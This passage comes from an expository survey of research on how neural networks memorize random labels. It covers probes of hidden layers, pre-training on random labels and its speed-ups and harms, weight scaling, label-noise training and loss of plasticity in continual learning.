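| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | Network | 28.4 | 20.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| | Probe | 38.0 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.0 |
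| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Network | 67.4 | 51.5 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| | Probe | 67.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 43.9 |

The probe was more accurate than the network's own output in every case except the ResNet with 20% of its labels replaced. Ketha and Ramaswamy call the additional accuracy latent generalization. When they fitted the probe with true labels instead, its accuracy at 80% corruption rose to 96%, 80%, 15% and 66% for the four networks. Five standard probes, including nearest neighbours and logistic regression, were about as accurate as theirs when fitted with the partly random labels, so the effect doesn't depend on one method.

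At most part of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the network's arises because the hidden layers learned the true classes and the output layer fails to use them. When Ketha and Ramaswamy used the same corrupted labels to fit the probe to an untrained network, it was still more accurate than the trained network's output at every corruption level above 20%. For MNIST at 80% corruption, the probe was no more accurate on any layer of the trained network than on the untrained network, so the rise from 32% to 83% in the table required no learned features. In most other cases, the probe was more accurate on at least one trained layer than on the untrained network, so training did add something. But much of the gap arises because the probe averages over many noisy labels, whereas the network has fitted each of them exactly.

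In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), Ketha and Ramaswamy tracked the probe during training. In most networks, the probe's accuracy and the network's test accuracy rose together in the first epochs. As the network memorized the wrong labels, the probe's accuracy in the best layers fell less than the network's test accuracy and then levelled off. In ResNet-18, however, at high levels of corruption, the probe on some early layers was already more accurate before training than the network's output ever became. These layers have 16,384 activations each, which may explain why their random features work so well.

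The follow-up also introduces a linear probe, which has the same form as a network's last layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the last layer's weights with the probe's, and in many cases this improved the network's test accuracy without further training. The last hidden layer of these networks therefore still contained class information that a linear readout could use. This method needs training labels that are partly correct. If the labels are entirely random, a probe fitted to them can't recover the classes by averaging, so the hidden layers can improve test accuracy only if someone supplies true labels afterwards.

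### Image-specific information after ordinary training

Networks trained on true labels also encode details that distinguish one training image from another. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* by giving each training image a second, random label that stays fixed. A small additional output layer, the random label prediction head, learns to predict this label from the network's activations. The head's errors change only the head's own weights, so the rest of the network trains on the true labels as usual.

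Becker and colleagues applied the method to ViT-B/32, an image transformer with 12 blocks, trained on ImageNet with 100,000 possible random labels. By the end of training, a head on the final activations predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001% for guessing. This accuracy depends partly on the size of the head, because more possible labels give it more weights, which eventually raises accuracy. But the same kind of head failed to fit the labels when they trained it on an untrained network, so the head alone cannot memorize the images.

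Random weights preserve enough similarity between images for a probe to recognize many true classes, but they don't separate individual images well enough for a linear head to fit arbitrary labels. That separation develops with training and increases with depth. Heads attached after the first block predicted almost none of the random labels, while those in later blocks reached high accuracy. Later blocks are computed from the first block's activations, so they can't contain more information about the image. They only make the image-specific details easier for a linear layer to use.

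The transformer's final activations supported both the true classes and 70% of the arbitrary labels, so image-specific detail and class information can exist in the same layer. The ResNet's last layers therefore did not have to lose class information in order to tell images apart. More likely, they lost it because training on random labels did not reward keeping images of the same class together. Inactive neurons in the late layers may also contribute.

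Ketha and Ramaswamy ran a similar test on networks trained with true labels, fitting their subspace probe to arbitrary labels. The probe fitted them well in AlexNets trained on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where test accuracy was low, but less well in the more accurate networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They suggest that features that generalize well may allow less memorization, though the datasets also differ in difficulty.

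Memorization can happen before the last layers. Becker and colleagues penalized the transformer for producing final activations from which the head could predict the random labels. The accuracy of the head on the last block dropped sharply, but heads on blocks 2 to 6 became more accurate. Heads that predicted the true classes also improved in the earlier blocks, so the transformer was turning image-specific details into class information earlier.

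## Why can pre-training on random labels speed up later training?

A network that has memorized random labels often separates the true classes no better than an untrained one, yet it can be a better starting point for further training. To test this, researchers pre-train a network on random labels, train it on a later task with new labels, new images or both, and compare it with a network that starts that task from random weights. Pre-training can change both how fast the network fits the new training set and its final accuracy on test images, though not always in the same direction.

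### The first experiments

In *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training*, Pondenkandath, Alberti and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to use unlabelled videos. They reasoned that the shared machinery for memorization that Li and colleagues had proposed might also help with a real task. Their network, C3D, recognizes actions in videos using filters that span both time and space.

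For the largest test, they assigned random labels to about 40% of Sports-1M, a collection of a million YouTube videos, and trained the network on them for 200 epochs. They then trained it with correct labels on Kinetics, which has about 300,000 clips in 400 classes. They also used two smaller datasets, UCF-101 and HMDB51, pre-training on one with random labels and then training on the other, in both directions. The table gives the percent validation accuracy on the later task.

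| Later task | No pre-training | Pre-training on random labels | Pre-training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 35.0 | 40.2 | 69.8 |
| UCF-101 | 32.9 | 34.6 | not tested |
| HMDB51 | 17.4 | 18.2 | not tested |

On Kinetics, random labels gave about 15% of the improvement that correct labels gave, though the run with correct labels also used all of Sports-1M. Pondenkandath and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so the two smaller gains could be due to chance.

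In another experiment, they let a network memorize random labels, reshuffled the labels after a fixed number of epochs, and repeated this several times. The network memorized the first set slowly and the later sets much faster. They concluded that the network had built a "memorization infrastructure". But they did not check whether the weights had become larger, which can also speed up training.

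### How larger weights speed up training

Training with cross-entropy tends to enlarge the weights. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further by multiplying all its scores by a constant above 1.

Larger weights in one layer increase the effect of training the layer below. Take a single hidden neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, so that the network's output is a·g(⟨w, x⟩). If the neuron is active and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, a gradient step of size η changes w by

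Δw = −ηδa·x.

This in turn changes the output by

a⟨Δw, x⟩ = −ηδa²‖x‖².

Doubling a therefore quadruples the effect of the step on the output at the same learning rate. In kernel theory, larger weights increase the entries of the tangent kernel H, so the error shrinks faster. Any pre-training that enlarges the weights could give a network this advantage, even if the network learned nothing about the images. A higher learning rate or larger initial weights could produce a similar speed-up.

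Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, worked out how random labels can produce this growth. In their model, the outgoing weight *a* starts close to zero, so *w* learns very slowly at first. The gradient for *a* depends on the correlation between the labels and the neuron's activations. With *N* random labels, this correlation arises only by chance and is typically about 1/√*N* in size. Because the same examples return at every step, the correlation keeps pushing *a* in the same direction, and *a* grows steadily. When the true labels replace the random ones, *a* is already large and *w* learns quickly. Chance correlations are larger in a smaller training set, so *a* grows faster.

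Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on a synthetic task called sparse parity. Each input was a list of random signs, and the label was the product of a few of them, which the network had to identify. Training first on a small set of examples sped up later learning of the true rule about as much with random labels as with true ones. In both cases, the second layer's weights grew quickly relative to the first layer's. In a separate test, they made the first layer's initial weights smaller and the later layers' larger. With the best such scaling, a network trained on all the data from the start did as well as one trained on a small subset. The small subset's advantage therefore came from the balance between the layers, which one can also set by hand.

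### Controlling for the size of the weights

After pre-training, Maennel and colleagues removed the effect of weight size by multiplying each layer's weights by a constant so that the sum of their squares returned to its value at initialization. They also replaced the last layer with a new random one. The later task used different images from the same dataset, so the network could not benefit from having trained on the same images before.

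In their main example, they pre-trained VGG16 for 120 epochs on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with five random classes. They then trained it on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images, with either the true labels or ten random classes. In both cases, the pre-trained network fitted its new training set faster than a network starting from random weights, on average over 12 runs. However, its final test accuracy on true labels was lower, and pre-training slowed later training with other settings.

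Maennel and colleagues next tested whether the covariance of the first-layer filters could explain the faster training. They used a small network with one convolutional layer of 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 256 units. They pre-trained it on 10,000 images with random labels and calculated the covariance matrix of the trained filters. For a new network, they drew 64 filters from a normal distribution with mean zero and that covariance, and initialized all the other weights as usual. Within measurement error, this network trained as fast as one given the pre-trained filters. Pre-trained networks trained even faster when they skipped rescaling the weights, so weight size accounts for part of the speedup seen without rescaling.

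None of the newly drawn filters was a copy of a trained one, so the speedup depended only on the shape of the filters' distribution, not on what individual filters had stored about particular images and labels. By Proposition 1, this shape depends on the principal components of the data and the eigenvalue map. In this small network, the benefit of pre-training therefore comes mostly from the images rather than the random labels.

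Trockman and colleagues saw a more limited benefit in deeper networks. They drew filters from the covariances of networks trained on true labels. These filters sped up training at first, but the advantage over standard initialization soon faded. Copying the trained filters usually worked better than drawing new ones.

Even if the weights are rescaled to their original size, pre-training can make the layer's outputs larger by stretching the filters towards high-variance components. A filter of length 1 along a principal component with data variance s produces outputs with variance s. In the two-pixel example, a filter along the first component has an output variance of 1.9, while filters in random directions average 1.0. Larger outputs lead to larger gradients in the next layer. The newly drawn filters can also produce larger outputs, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of useful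 directions from the benefit of larger outputs.

### Building the layers from the data alone

If the principal components of the data explain the gain, it should be possible to calculate good initial weights from the images without pre-training. Maennel and colleagues tried this, using no labels, in a network with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each. For the first layer, they calculated the principal components of the 3 by 3 image patches and used the 16 with the largest variance as filters, each multiplied by a chosen factor. They then passed the training images through this layer and took 3 by 3 patches of its output, each containing 144 numbers. They used the 16 leading principal components of these patches as the filters of the second layer, and built the third layer in the same way.

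After 100 steps of training on 20,000 images with true labels, the network's test accuracy was 31% with standard initialization, 33% with one constructed layer, 37% with two and 40% with three. The next table shows accuracies, in percent, for different ways of initializing all three layers.

| Initial filters in the three layers | Test accuracy, 100 steps | Training accuracy, 1,000 steps | Test accuracy, 1,000 steps |
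|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random weights | 31 | 58 | 53 |
| Leading principal components | 40 | 68 | 56 |
| Pre-trained on random labels | 39 | 78 | 57 |
| Components of intermediate rank | 26 | 62 | 59 |
| Components with the least variance | 15 | 47 | 44 |

Maennel and colleagues conclude that the constructed filters match pre-trained ones, which holds for the first 100 steps and for test accuracy. After 1,000 steps, however, the pre-trained network had fitted 78% of its training images, while the network with constructed filters had fitted only 68%. Pre-training these three layers on random labels therefore speeds up fitting more than the leading components alone do.

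The choice of components mattered much more than the factors. Three different sets of factors gave test accuracies between 40% and 43% after 100 steps, while filters along the components with the least variance did far worse than random ones, possibly because they respond only weakly to most patches. The intermediate components also started slowly but had the highest test accuracy in the table after 1,000 steps, so the components that give a fast start don't necessarily give the best accuracy.

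### How common is the speed-up?

Maennel and colleagues trained 3,120 networks to find out how often pre-training helps, in two sweeps on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. They used simple convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-18, and randomly varied the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights and the number of pre-training images. On CIFAR-10 they also varied the number of random classes and the length of pre-training. They measured each run's speed by the area under its training accuracy curve, which is larger if accuracy rises sooner.

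Pre-training often made later training faster and rarely made it slower. Transferring all the layers generally helped more than transferring only the first. But the ImageNet results are weaker evidence than they look, because in the sweep with smaller training sets (25,000 or 50,000 images for pre-training and 50,000 for the later task), only the ResNets gained, and these were the networks Maennel and colleagues had not rescaled.

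Maennel and colleagues did not rescale the ResNets' weights because these networks have shortcut connections. In a network without shortcuts, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant multiplies everything after it by the same constant, apart from the biases, so the predicted classes stay the same. A shortcut adds a block's input to its output, so rescaling the weights inside the block changes the balance between the two and therefore the predictions. Every ResNet on ImageNet trained faster after pre-training, but Maennel and colleagues acknowledge that larger weights may be the reason.

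The sweeps also compare each pre-trained network with a randomly initialized one trained with the same settings. Pre-training often helps at a given learning rate and initial scale, but the sweeps don't establish that it beats a random start with the best settings. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, tuning each layer's scale was enough to remove a similar advantage.

### One epoch saves one epoch

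Maennel and colleagues showed that pre-training on random labels can speed up later training, but did not relate the time saved to the length of pre-training. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) measured this relation in a network with six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The later task was always to memorize random labels for CIFAR-10 images. Because they studied only memorization, they could change the images and labels freely and separate training speed from generalization.

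With random labels, training accuracy starts at 10%, rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off near 100%. Yu and Guth found that an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, fits it well:

training accuracy after t epochs ≈ 10% + 90% / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))).

The constant k sets how steeply accuracy rises, and t₀ is the epoch when the curve is steepest and accuracy is halfway between 10% and 100%. The measure of training time is t₀, so pre-training helps if it lowers t₀ on the later task.

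Yu and Guth saved copies of the network at many points during pre-training and trained each copy on the later task. When both tasks used the same images with different random labels, t₀ fell by about one epoch for each additional epoch of pre-training, after a warm-up of about five epochs. For example, if t₀ was 30 epochs after 10 epochs of pre-training, it would be about 20 after 20. They call this one-for-one reduction equivalent transfer, and they found it with four different sets of pre-training labels.

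Once the warm-up is over, changing the labels early or late makes little difference to the total number of epochs, so most of the progress a network makes while memorizing doesn't depend on which labels it memorizes. Pre-training therefore saves no computation overall unless one can reuse the pre-trained network for several tasks. The total can't stay constant indefinitely, because a network always needs some epochs to fit new random labels.

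Pre-training can speed up later training even if the network hasn't seen the later task's images before. Yu and Guth split the training set into two halves, pre-trained on one and used the other for the later task. With this split, each additional epoch of pre-training saved slightly more than one epoch of later training.

These savings are too large to come only from skipping the start-up period that Attri and Guth had found in similar networks. That period lasts about 700 updates, which is less than two epochs with 50,000 images, but in Yu and Guth's experiments t₀ was still falling after ten epochs of pre-training.

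### Random pixels can work even better

Yu and Guth next pre-trained networks on images in which every pixel had an independent random colour, but still used photographs for the later task. During the first few epochs of pre-training, t₀ fell steeply, then levelled off and rose slightly. For some lengths of pre-training, each epoch on noise saved more than one epoch on photographs, so training on noise first took fewer epochs in total than training on photographs from the start. They call this non-equivalent transfer.

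They then tested whether the pre-training task has to stay the same from epoch to epoch. When they drew new random labels for the photographs after every epoch, the benefit disappeared, and later training took longer than it did from random weights. This fits the mechanism Liu and colleagues describe, in which chance correlations between images and fixed labels push the weights in the same direction every epoch, while correlations with redrawn labels push them in a different direction each time.

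Pre-training can speed up later training even when the network memorizes nothing. Yu and Guth replaced the random-pixel images with new ones after every epoch, so the network saw each image only once. Its accuracy in pre-training never rose above 10%, yet later training was still faster than from random weights. The gain was smaller than with fixed random-pixel images.

Yu and Guth conclude that the labels must stay fixed but the images need not. They argue that redrawing labels creates conflicts because the same photograph appears again with a different label, whereas a new noise image has no earlier label to conflict with. However, one experiment used photographs and the other noise, so the two are not directly comparable. And if every image is new, keeping the list of labels fixed makes no difference, because no image appears twice. Redrawing the labels of a fixed set of noise images would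 better test whether conflicting labels are the cause.

### Which weights carry the effect?

To find which weights produce the speedup, Yu and Guth kept one type of pre-trained weight at a time and reset the others to their initial values. The three types are the convolutional weights, the fully connected weights of the last layer, and the scales and offsets of batch normalization. Batch normalization follows each convolutional layer. It standardizes the mean and variance of the layer's outputs, then adjusts them with the learned scales and offsets. The table shows how much the norm of each type (the square root of the sum of squares) grew during pre-training, and whether keeping only that type sped up later training.

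| Weights kept | Growth after 45 epochs of random labels | Growth after 15 epochs of random pixels | Faster later training? | Still faster after rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 1.05-fold | 1.01-fold | Hardly | – |
| Convolutional | 1.14-fold | 1.19-fold | Yes | Yes |
| Last layer | 23.70-fold | 14.40-fold | Yes | No |

The last layer's contribution came entirely from the size of its weights. When Yu and Guth shrank them back to their initial norm, the benefit disappeared. Judging by the formula for a single neuron, if the last layer's weights are 23.7 times as large, a gradient step on the layers below changes the scores by about 23.7², or 560, times as much, as long as the softmax is not saturated. Pondenkandath and colleagues did not control for the last layer's size, so it may account for some or all of the faster memorization they saw after reshuffling.

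By contrast, rescaling the convolutional weights after pre-training on random labels made almost no difference. Batch normalization also standardizes the size of each layer's outputs, so the gain can't come from stronger signals, though it might in the experiments of Maennel and colleagues.

After pre-training on random pixels, rescaling the convolutional weights weakened the effect but did not remove it. Yu and Guth infer that weight size contributes in this case. It must do so differently than in the last layer, because batch normalization cancels the scale of the weights before it. Larger weights before batch normalization receive smaller gradients and change direction more slowly, so perhaps they help the network keep its pre-trained structure for longer.

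### How much of it is in the covariance?

Yu and Guth then asked whether the covariance of the convolutional weights explains their share of the effect, as it had in the small network of Maennel and colleagues. They wrote the weights of each layer as a matrix W with one row per neuron and split it into three factors:

W = U S Vᵀ.

This is the singular value decomposition. If the rows of W form a cloud of points, the columns of V are the directions along which the cloud is stretched, and S contains the amount of stretching along each one. U gives each neuron's position in the cloud with the stretching undone. For n neurons, the covariance (calculated without subtracting the mean) is

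C = WᵀW / n = V (S² / n) Vᵀ,

so it depends on S and V but not on U.

This makes two tests possible. In the first, Yu and Guth kept the pre-trained S and V and took U from the initial weights, which preserves the covariance but not the individual filters. In the second, they kept the pre-trained U and reset S and V. Replacing any factor changes a layer's outputs, so the next layer no longer receives the inputs it was trained on. Yu and Guth corrected for this with the rotation method from *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*.

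Keeping only U removed the benefit completely. Keeping the covariance preserved part of it, whether pre-training used random labels or random pixels. After short pre-training, the covariance alone worked better than the full set of convolutional weights. But its benefit stopped growing after about ten epochs, while the benefit of the full weights kept growing. The rest of the benefit must depend on how U and the covariance fit together, because U has no effect by itself. In the small network of Maennel and colleagues, the covariance was enough, but that network had only one convolutional layer.

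### Why random pixels challenge the alignment explanation

According to Maennel and colleagues, pre-training helps because the first-layer weights align with the principal components of the data. When the later task uses similar images, the filters already vary along the right directions. This alignment can't explain a benefit from pre-training on random pixels. Independent pixels with equal variance have a covariance matrix that is a multiple of the identity, so the data vary equally in all directions. By Proposition 1, the covariance of the first-layer weights must then also be a multiple of the identity, as it was before training. The first layer therefore learns no preferred directions, including those of photographs.

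Yu and Guth's noise images come close to this ideal, but standardizing the pixels with the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel in CIFAR-10 left small differences between the colours. These differences contain no information about which patterns are common in photographs, such as smooth patches and edges, so they are unlikely to explain the gain.

The result shows that pre-training can help in ways other than alignment, though it doesn't rule out that alignment helps too. With photographs, several of these effects may operate at once. For example, the deeper layers may learn a useful covariance even from noise. Proposition 1 applies only to the first layer, and the inputs of later layers do have preferred directions. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their average is nonzero and points in a particular direction. Neighbouring outputs of a convolutional layer also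 depend on some of the same pixels, which can make them correlated. This structure comes from the architecture and the weights, so it would be present with both noise and photographs. Yu and Guth reset all six convolutional layers together, so their experiments don't show which layers are responsible for the benefit.

Some evidence from larger models suggests that pre-training can help with memorization even when the two tasks have very different inputs. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, trained GPT-2 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. It fitted 34.2% of the labels when it started from random weights and 93.9% when it started from weights trained on text. The image input layer was new in both cases, so it could not have been aligned with anything. However, the weights trained on text included many more very large values. It is also unexplained why, after training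 on random labels, the two networks scored 2.5% and 6.3% on test images, well below the 10% expected from guessing.

No one has explained why one epoch of pre-training saves almost exactly one epoch later, or why noise can be more efficient than the task itself. The growth of the last layer is part of the explanation, but it doesn't predict either rate. Yu and Guth used only one architecture and one set of photographs, and their later task always had random labels. It is unknown whether an epoch of random labels saves a fixed amount of training on true labels.

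## When does pre-training on random labels do harm?

Pre-training on random labels can make a network fit its new training set more slowly than if it had started from random weights. It can also make the network less accurate on test images, even if it fits the training set just as fast. The two harms seem to have different causes, and they require different remedies.

### Neurons that stop responding

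Maennel and colleagues pre-trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with two groups of settings. One produced the speed-up described earlier, and the other a slowdown.

| Setting | Faster later training | Slower later training |
|---|---|---|
| Random classes in pre-training | 5 | 50 |
| Scale of the initial weights | 0.526 | 0.612 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Epochs of pre-training | 120 | 80 |

Pre-training lowered the final test accuracy on true labels with both groups of settings. Because four settings differ, the comparison doesn't show which one causes the slowdown.

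To see what had changed inside the networks, Maennel and colleagues counted how many of 5,000 test images activated each neuron, meaning its output was above zero. Before pre-training, the counts had the same distribution in both networks. During pre-training, neurons in the later layers came to respond to fewer images, which the researchers call specialization. In the network that later trained slowly, neurons became much less active than in the other. The researchers also tracked activity over time in two smaller networks, where it dropped abruptly in the upper layers when the later task began and never recovered.

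If a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every training image, its weights stay fixed unless changes in earlier layers make it active again. This is because its gradient is Σⱼ δₖⱼxⱼ, and δₖⱼ is zero for every image j that leaves the neuron inactive. A specialized neuron is already close to this state. If only 1% of the 25,000 images in the later task activate it, a few large updates for those 250 images may be enough to make it inactive for all of them. Each inactive neuron reduces the network's capacity for the later task, and the lost capacity could outweigh the benefit of better filters in the early layers.

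If lost capacity is the problem, a wider network should be harmed less. Maennel and colleagues tested this by pre-training a small network for 100 epochs on 10,000 images with two random classes. The network had two convolutional layers of 16 filters and one fully connected hidden layer. Pre-training slowed later training when the fully connected layer had 64 units, but widening it to 1,024 units reduced the slowdown. This supports their explanation, though width also changes training in other ways. Reviving the silent neurons in a narrow network would be a more direct test. The experiment also shows that two random classes are enough to cause a slowdown.

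### Lower test accuracy without slower training

Pre-training on random labels can reduce test accuracy much more than it did in these experiments. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, pre-trained four kinds of convolutional networks on random labels and then trained them on the true labels of the same images, using four datasets that included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Nearly all the networks fitted the true labels completely, and as fast as networks that started from random weights, but with plain stochastic gradient descent their test accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower.

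A toy example shows how this can happen. Liu and colleagues drew 50 points from each of two well-separated clusters in a plane and trained a small ReLU network to tell the clusters apart. Starting from random weights, the network learned a simple boundary about midway between them. When first trained on random labels, it learned a convoluted boundary that wound between individual points. Training on the true labels then changed this boundary only enough to classify every point correctly, so it remained convoluted and passed close to many of the points.

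Liu and colleagues also tested whether three common additions to plain gradient descent could undo the harm. The table gives ResNet-18's test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 after training on true labels.

| Added to plain gradient descent | Starting from random weights | Starting from random-label pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
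| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Data augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization matters more for generalization than previously thought, because it steers training away from bad solutions long before the network fits the data. However, momentum alone removed almost all of the harm, and it is not usually considered a regularizer. Momentum adds 0.9 times the previous step to each new one, so if the gradient stays constant, the step size grows toward 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten times the plain step. Larger steps alone may therefore be enough to escape the bad solutions. Liu and colleagues kept to standard learning rates and acknowledge that an unusually large one might also have helped plain gradient descent.

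Step size may also explain why Maennel and colleagues found lower test accuracy even with momentum. Their learning rate was about 0.01, a tenth of the initial rate in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Momentum makes the effective step size ten times larger, which is comparable to that of the plain gradient descent that failed to escape.

Pre-training on random labels does not always lower test accuracy. When Maennel and colleagues pre-trained VGG16 this way on 500,000 ImageNet images, later training was sometimes faster and sometimes slower than without pre-training, and the final test accuracy was sometimes slightly higher.

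### A harsher kind of random labelling

Liu and colleagues altered the images as well as randomizing the labels. They made several copies of each training image, set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave each copy its own random label. To fit these labels, a network has to tell apart copies of the same image that differ only in which pixels are missing. This is the reverse of ordinary data augmentation, in which all copies of an image have the same label.

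With 10% of the pixels removed, test accuracy after plain gradient descent fell as the number of copies rose, steeply at first and then more gradually. With all three additions, the number of copies made no difference. The drop from 84.8% to 56.0% therefore probably overstates the harm from memorizing one random label per image.

### How far the weights move

Liu and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of weights as ‖W₁ − W₂‖ / ‖W₂‖, where W₂ is the later set. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they found the following average distances.

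| Start | Training | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Random labels, plain | 0.87 |
| Random weights | True labels, plain | 0.95 |
| Random weights | True labels, all three additions | 3.9 |
| After random labels | True labels, plain | 0.21 |
| After random labels | True labels, all three additions | 12.4 |

After pre-training, plain gradient descent thus found a solution for the true labels close to where it started, as in the toy example. Liu and colleagues interpret the last row as a sign that the additions drive the network far from the bad starting point, but most of the distance in that row comes from the weights shrinking. The distance is relative to the size of the final weights, which weight decay reduces. By the triangle inequality, a value of 12.4 is possible only if the pre-trained weights were between 11.4 and 13.4 times as large as the final ones. Batch normalization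 cancels such changes of scale, so the 12.4 is weak evidence of how much the function changed. The 0.21 is more informative, because two sets of weights this close must be similar in both size and direction.

### Escaping with noisy labels

Plain gradient descent stays near a bad solution because it has little reason to leave. Once a network fits every example exactly, the gradient for each example is zero, so every random batch also has a gradient of zero. (With cross-entropy the gradient never quite reaches zero, but it becomes very small.)

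In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) kept the gradients from vanishing by changing some of the labels at random at every step. They first used Liu and colleagues' method of pre-training on fixed random labels to produce a ResNet-18 that fitted all of the correct CIFAR-10 training labels but had a test accuracy of only 48%. They then continued training without data augmentation or weight decay, changing each label with a probability of 0.2 whenever it was used. Test accuracy rose to within one percentage point of that of a network trained normally from random weights.

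A model with only two weights shows how the noise works. Suppose the output is a·w and the target is 1. All pairs with aw = 1 fit exactly, including a = w = 1 and a = 4, w = ¼. They differ in how sharply the loss rises around them. With a squared-error loss of ½(aw − 1)², the curvatures in the two weight directions add up to a² + w², which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second. If r is the current error, a gradient step of size η replaces a by a − ηrw and w by w − ηra. Squaring and subtracting gives

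new (a² − w²) = (1 − η²r²) · old (a² − w²).

With exact labels, r is zero at any solution, so the weights stay there. If we add fresh noise to the target at each step, r is usually nonzero. If the steps are small, a² − w² then shrinks towards zero, and the weights drift to the flattest solution, where they are equal in size.

Damian and colleagues proved a similar result for much more general models. Under some smoothness conditions, training with label noise reaches a point where the gradient of L + λR is close to zero. L is the training loss and R is a penalty on curvature, which for small learning rates is a quarter of the sum of the curvatures in all weight directions. The strength of the penalty is λ = ησ²/B, where η is the learning rate, σ² the variance of the noise and B the batch size, so a larger learning rate makes the penalty stronger. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies λ by ten, which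 may be related to its success in Liu and colleagues' table, although their labels had no added noise. The theorem doesn't guarantee that flat solutions generalize, but in the experiments test accuracy rose as the curvature fell.

### Random labels and the first steps of training

Good training methods can restore the accuracy of a full network, but the result is different for networks with most of their weights removed. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) used such sparse networks to study the first few hundred steps of training. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from an early step, and repeated this process. If they reset the weights to step 500 or later, a network with 16.8% of its weights could match the full network's accuracy. Resetting to the initial weights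 gave worse results.

Those first 500 steps, or 1.25 epochs, therefore prepare the weights in some way that sparse networks need. Frankle and colleagues tested whether training on other tasks could do the same. Pre-training the full network on random labels for up to ten epochs gave sparse networks no advantage over random initial weights, and longer pre-training lowered their accuracy. But pre-training it for 40 epochs to predict how far each image had been rotated worked about as well as the 500 steps on true labels. The images therefore contain enough information to prepare the weights, but the network doesn't acquire it in a usable form by fitting random labels.

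Frankle and colleagues trained with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, the three additions that had removed the harm in Liu and colleagues' full networks. A sparse network may be less able to recover because it has fewer weights to adjust. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) reports that pre-training loses all of its benefit for sparse networks even when only half of the labels are random.

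### Long sequences of random labels

In continual learning, a network trains on one task after another without resetting its weights. Researchers often find that it becomes worse at learning new tasks, which they call loss of plasticity. They commonly test for this by training a network to memorize random labels for a set of images, drawing new random labels, and repeating. Every task is equally hard for a new network, so a decline over the sequence must come from changes in the trained network. Random labels have no pattern that generalizes, so the test measures only how well the network fits its training data.

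The choice of optimizer can cause an early failure. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used Adam to train a fully connected network with two hidden layers on randomly labelled MNIST digits. Soon after they began to redraw the labels, training became unstable and most of the ReLU units stopped activating. By default, Adam's running average of squared gradients adapts much more slowly than its average of the gradients themselves. Both averages are close to zero after the network has memorized a set of labels. When new labels arrive, the gradients jump, and Adam takes overly large steps until the average of squared gradients catches up. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a jump from almost zero to a constant gradient produces steps of up to 6.6 times the learning rate. Making the average of squared gradients adapt faster and adding a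 larger constant to the denominator of Adam's update prevented the failure.

Networks can lose plasticity even when training is stable. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023) trained networks on 50 successive sets of random labels for 1,200 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, spending 400 epochs (30,000 steps) on each set. The networks were deliberately small, with fully connected layers of 100 units. Kumar and colleagues measured the average training accuracy during each task, which is higher when a network learns faster. Networks trained with ordinary weight decay still lost a lot of plasticity on these tasks. Layer normalization, which standardizes each layer's activations separately for every image, prevented only part of the loss.

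Pulling the weights towards their initial values worked better than pulling them towards zero. This method, L2 Init, adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ is the list of current weights and θ₀ the initial ones. Weights that no longer affect the loss drift back to their initial values, where they can be used in a later task. Kumar and colleagues also tried pulling the weights towards a new random draw at each step, which worked much worse.

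### What causes the decline?

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked a small fully connected network just after its MNIST labels changed. The network is still confident in the old labels, so its loss is high and its gradients are large. Training first reduces this confidence, then fits the new labels. In the first phase, an update often raises or lowers a neuron's input for all images at once. As a result, some neurons become inactive for every image, while others become active for every image and are then purely linear. As the network learns the new labels, the updates become more varied and some of these neurons recover.

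This resembles the drop in activity that Maennel and colleagues saw, but the trigger can't be quite the same, because they replaced the last layer before the later task, which removed the network's confidence in the old labels.

If large, sudden updates do the damage, gradual changes should be safer. Lyle and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by redrawing between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time. They redrew smaller fractions more often, so that the total number of redrawn labels was the same. Changing 1% at a time had little effect, while larger fractions caused progressively faster declines. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, made the transition smoother. They slowly changed each image's old label into equal probabilities for all classes, and then into the new label. Across four benchmarks, this and other kinds of gradual transition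 substantially reduced the loss of plasticity. Liu and Mou also proved that gradient descent can follow a solution as it moves if each small change of task only slightly distorts the loss surface, an assumption that random relabelling may not satisfy.

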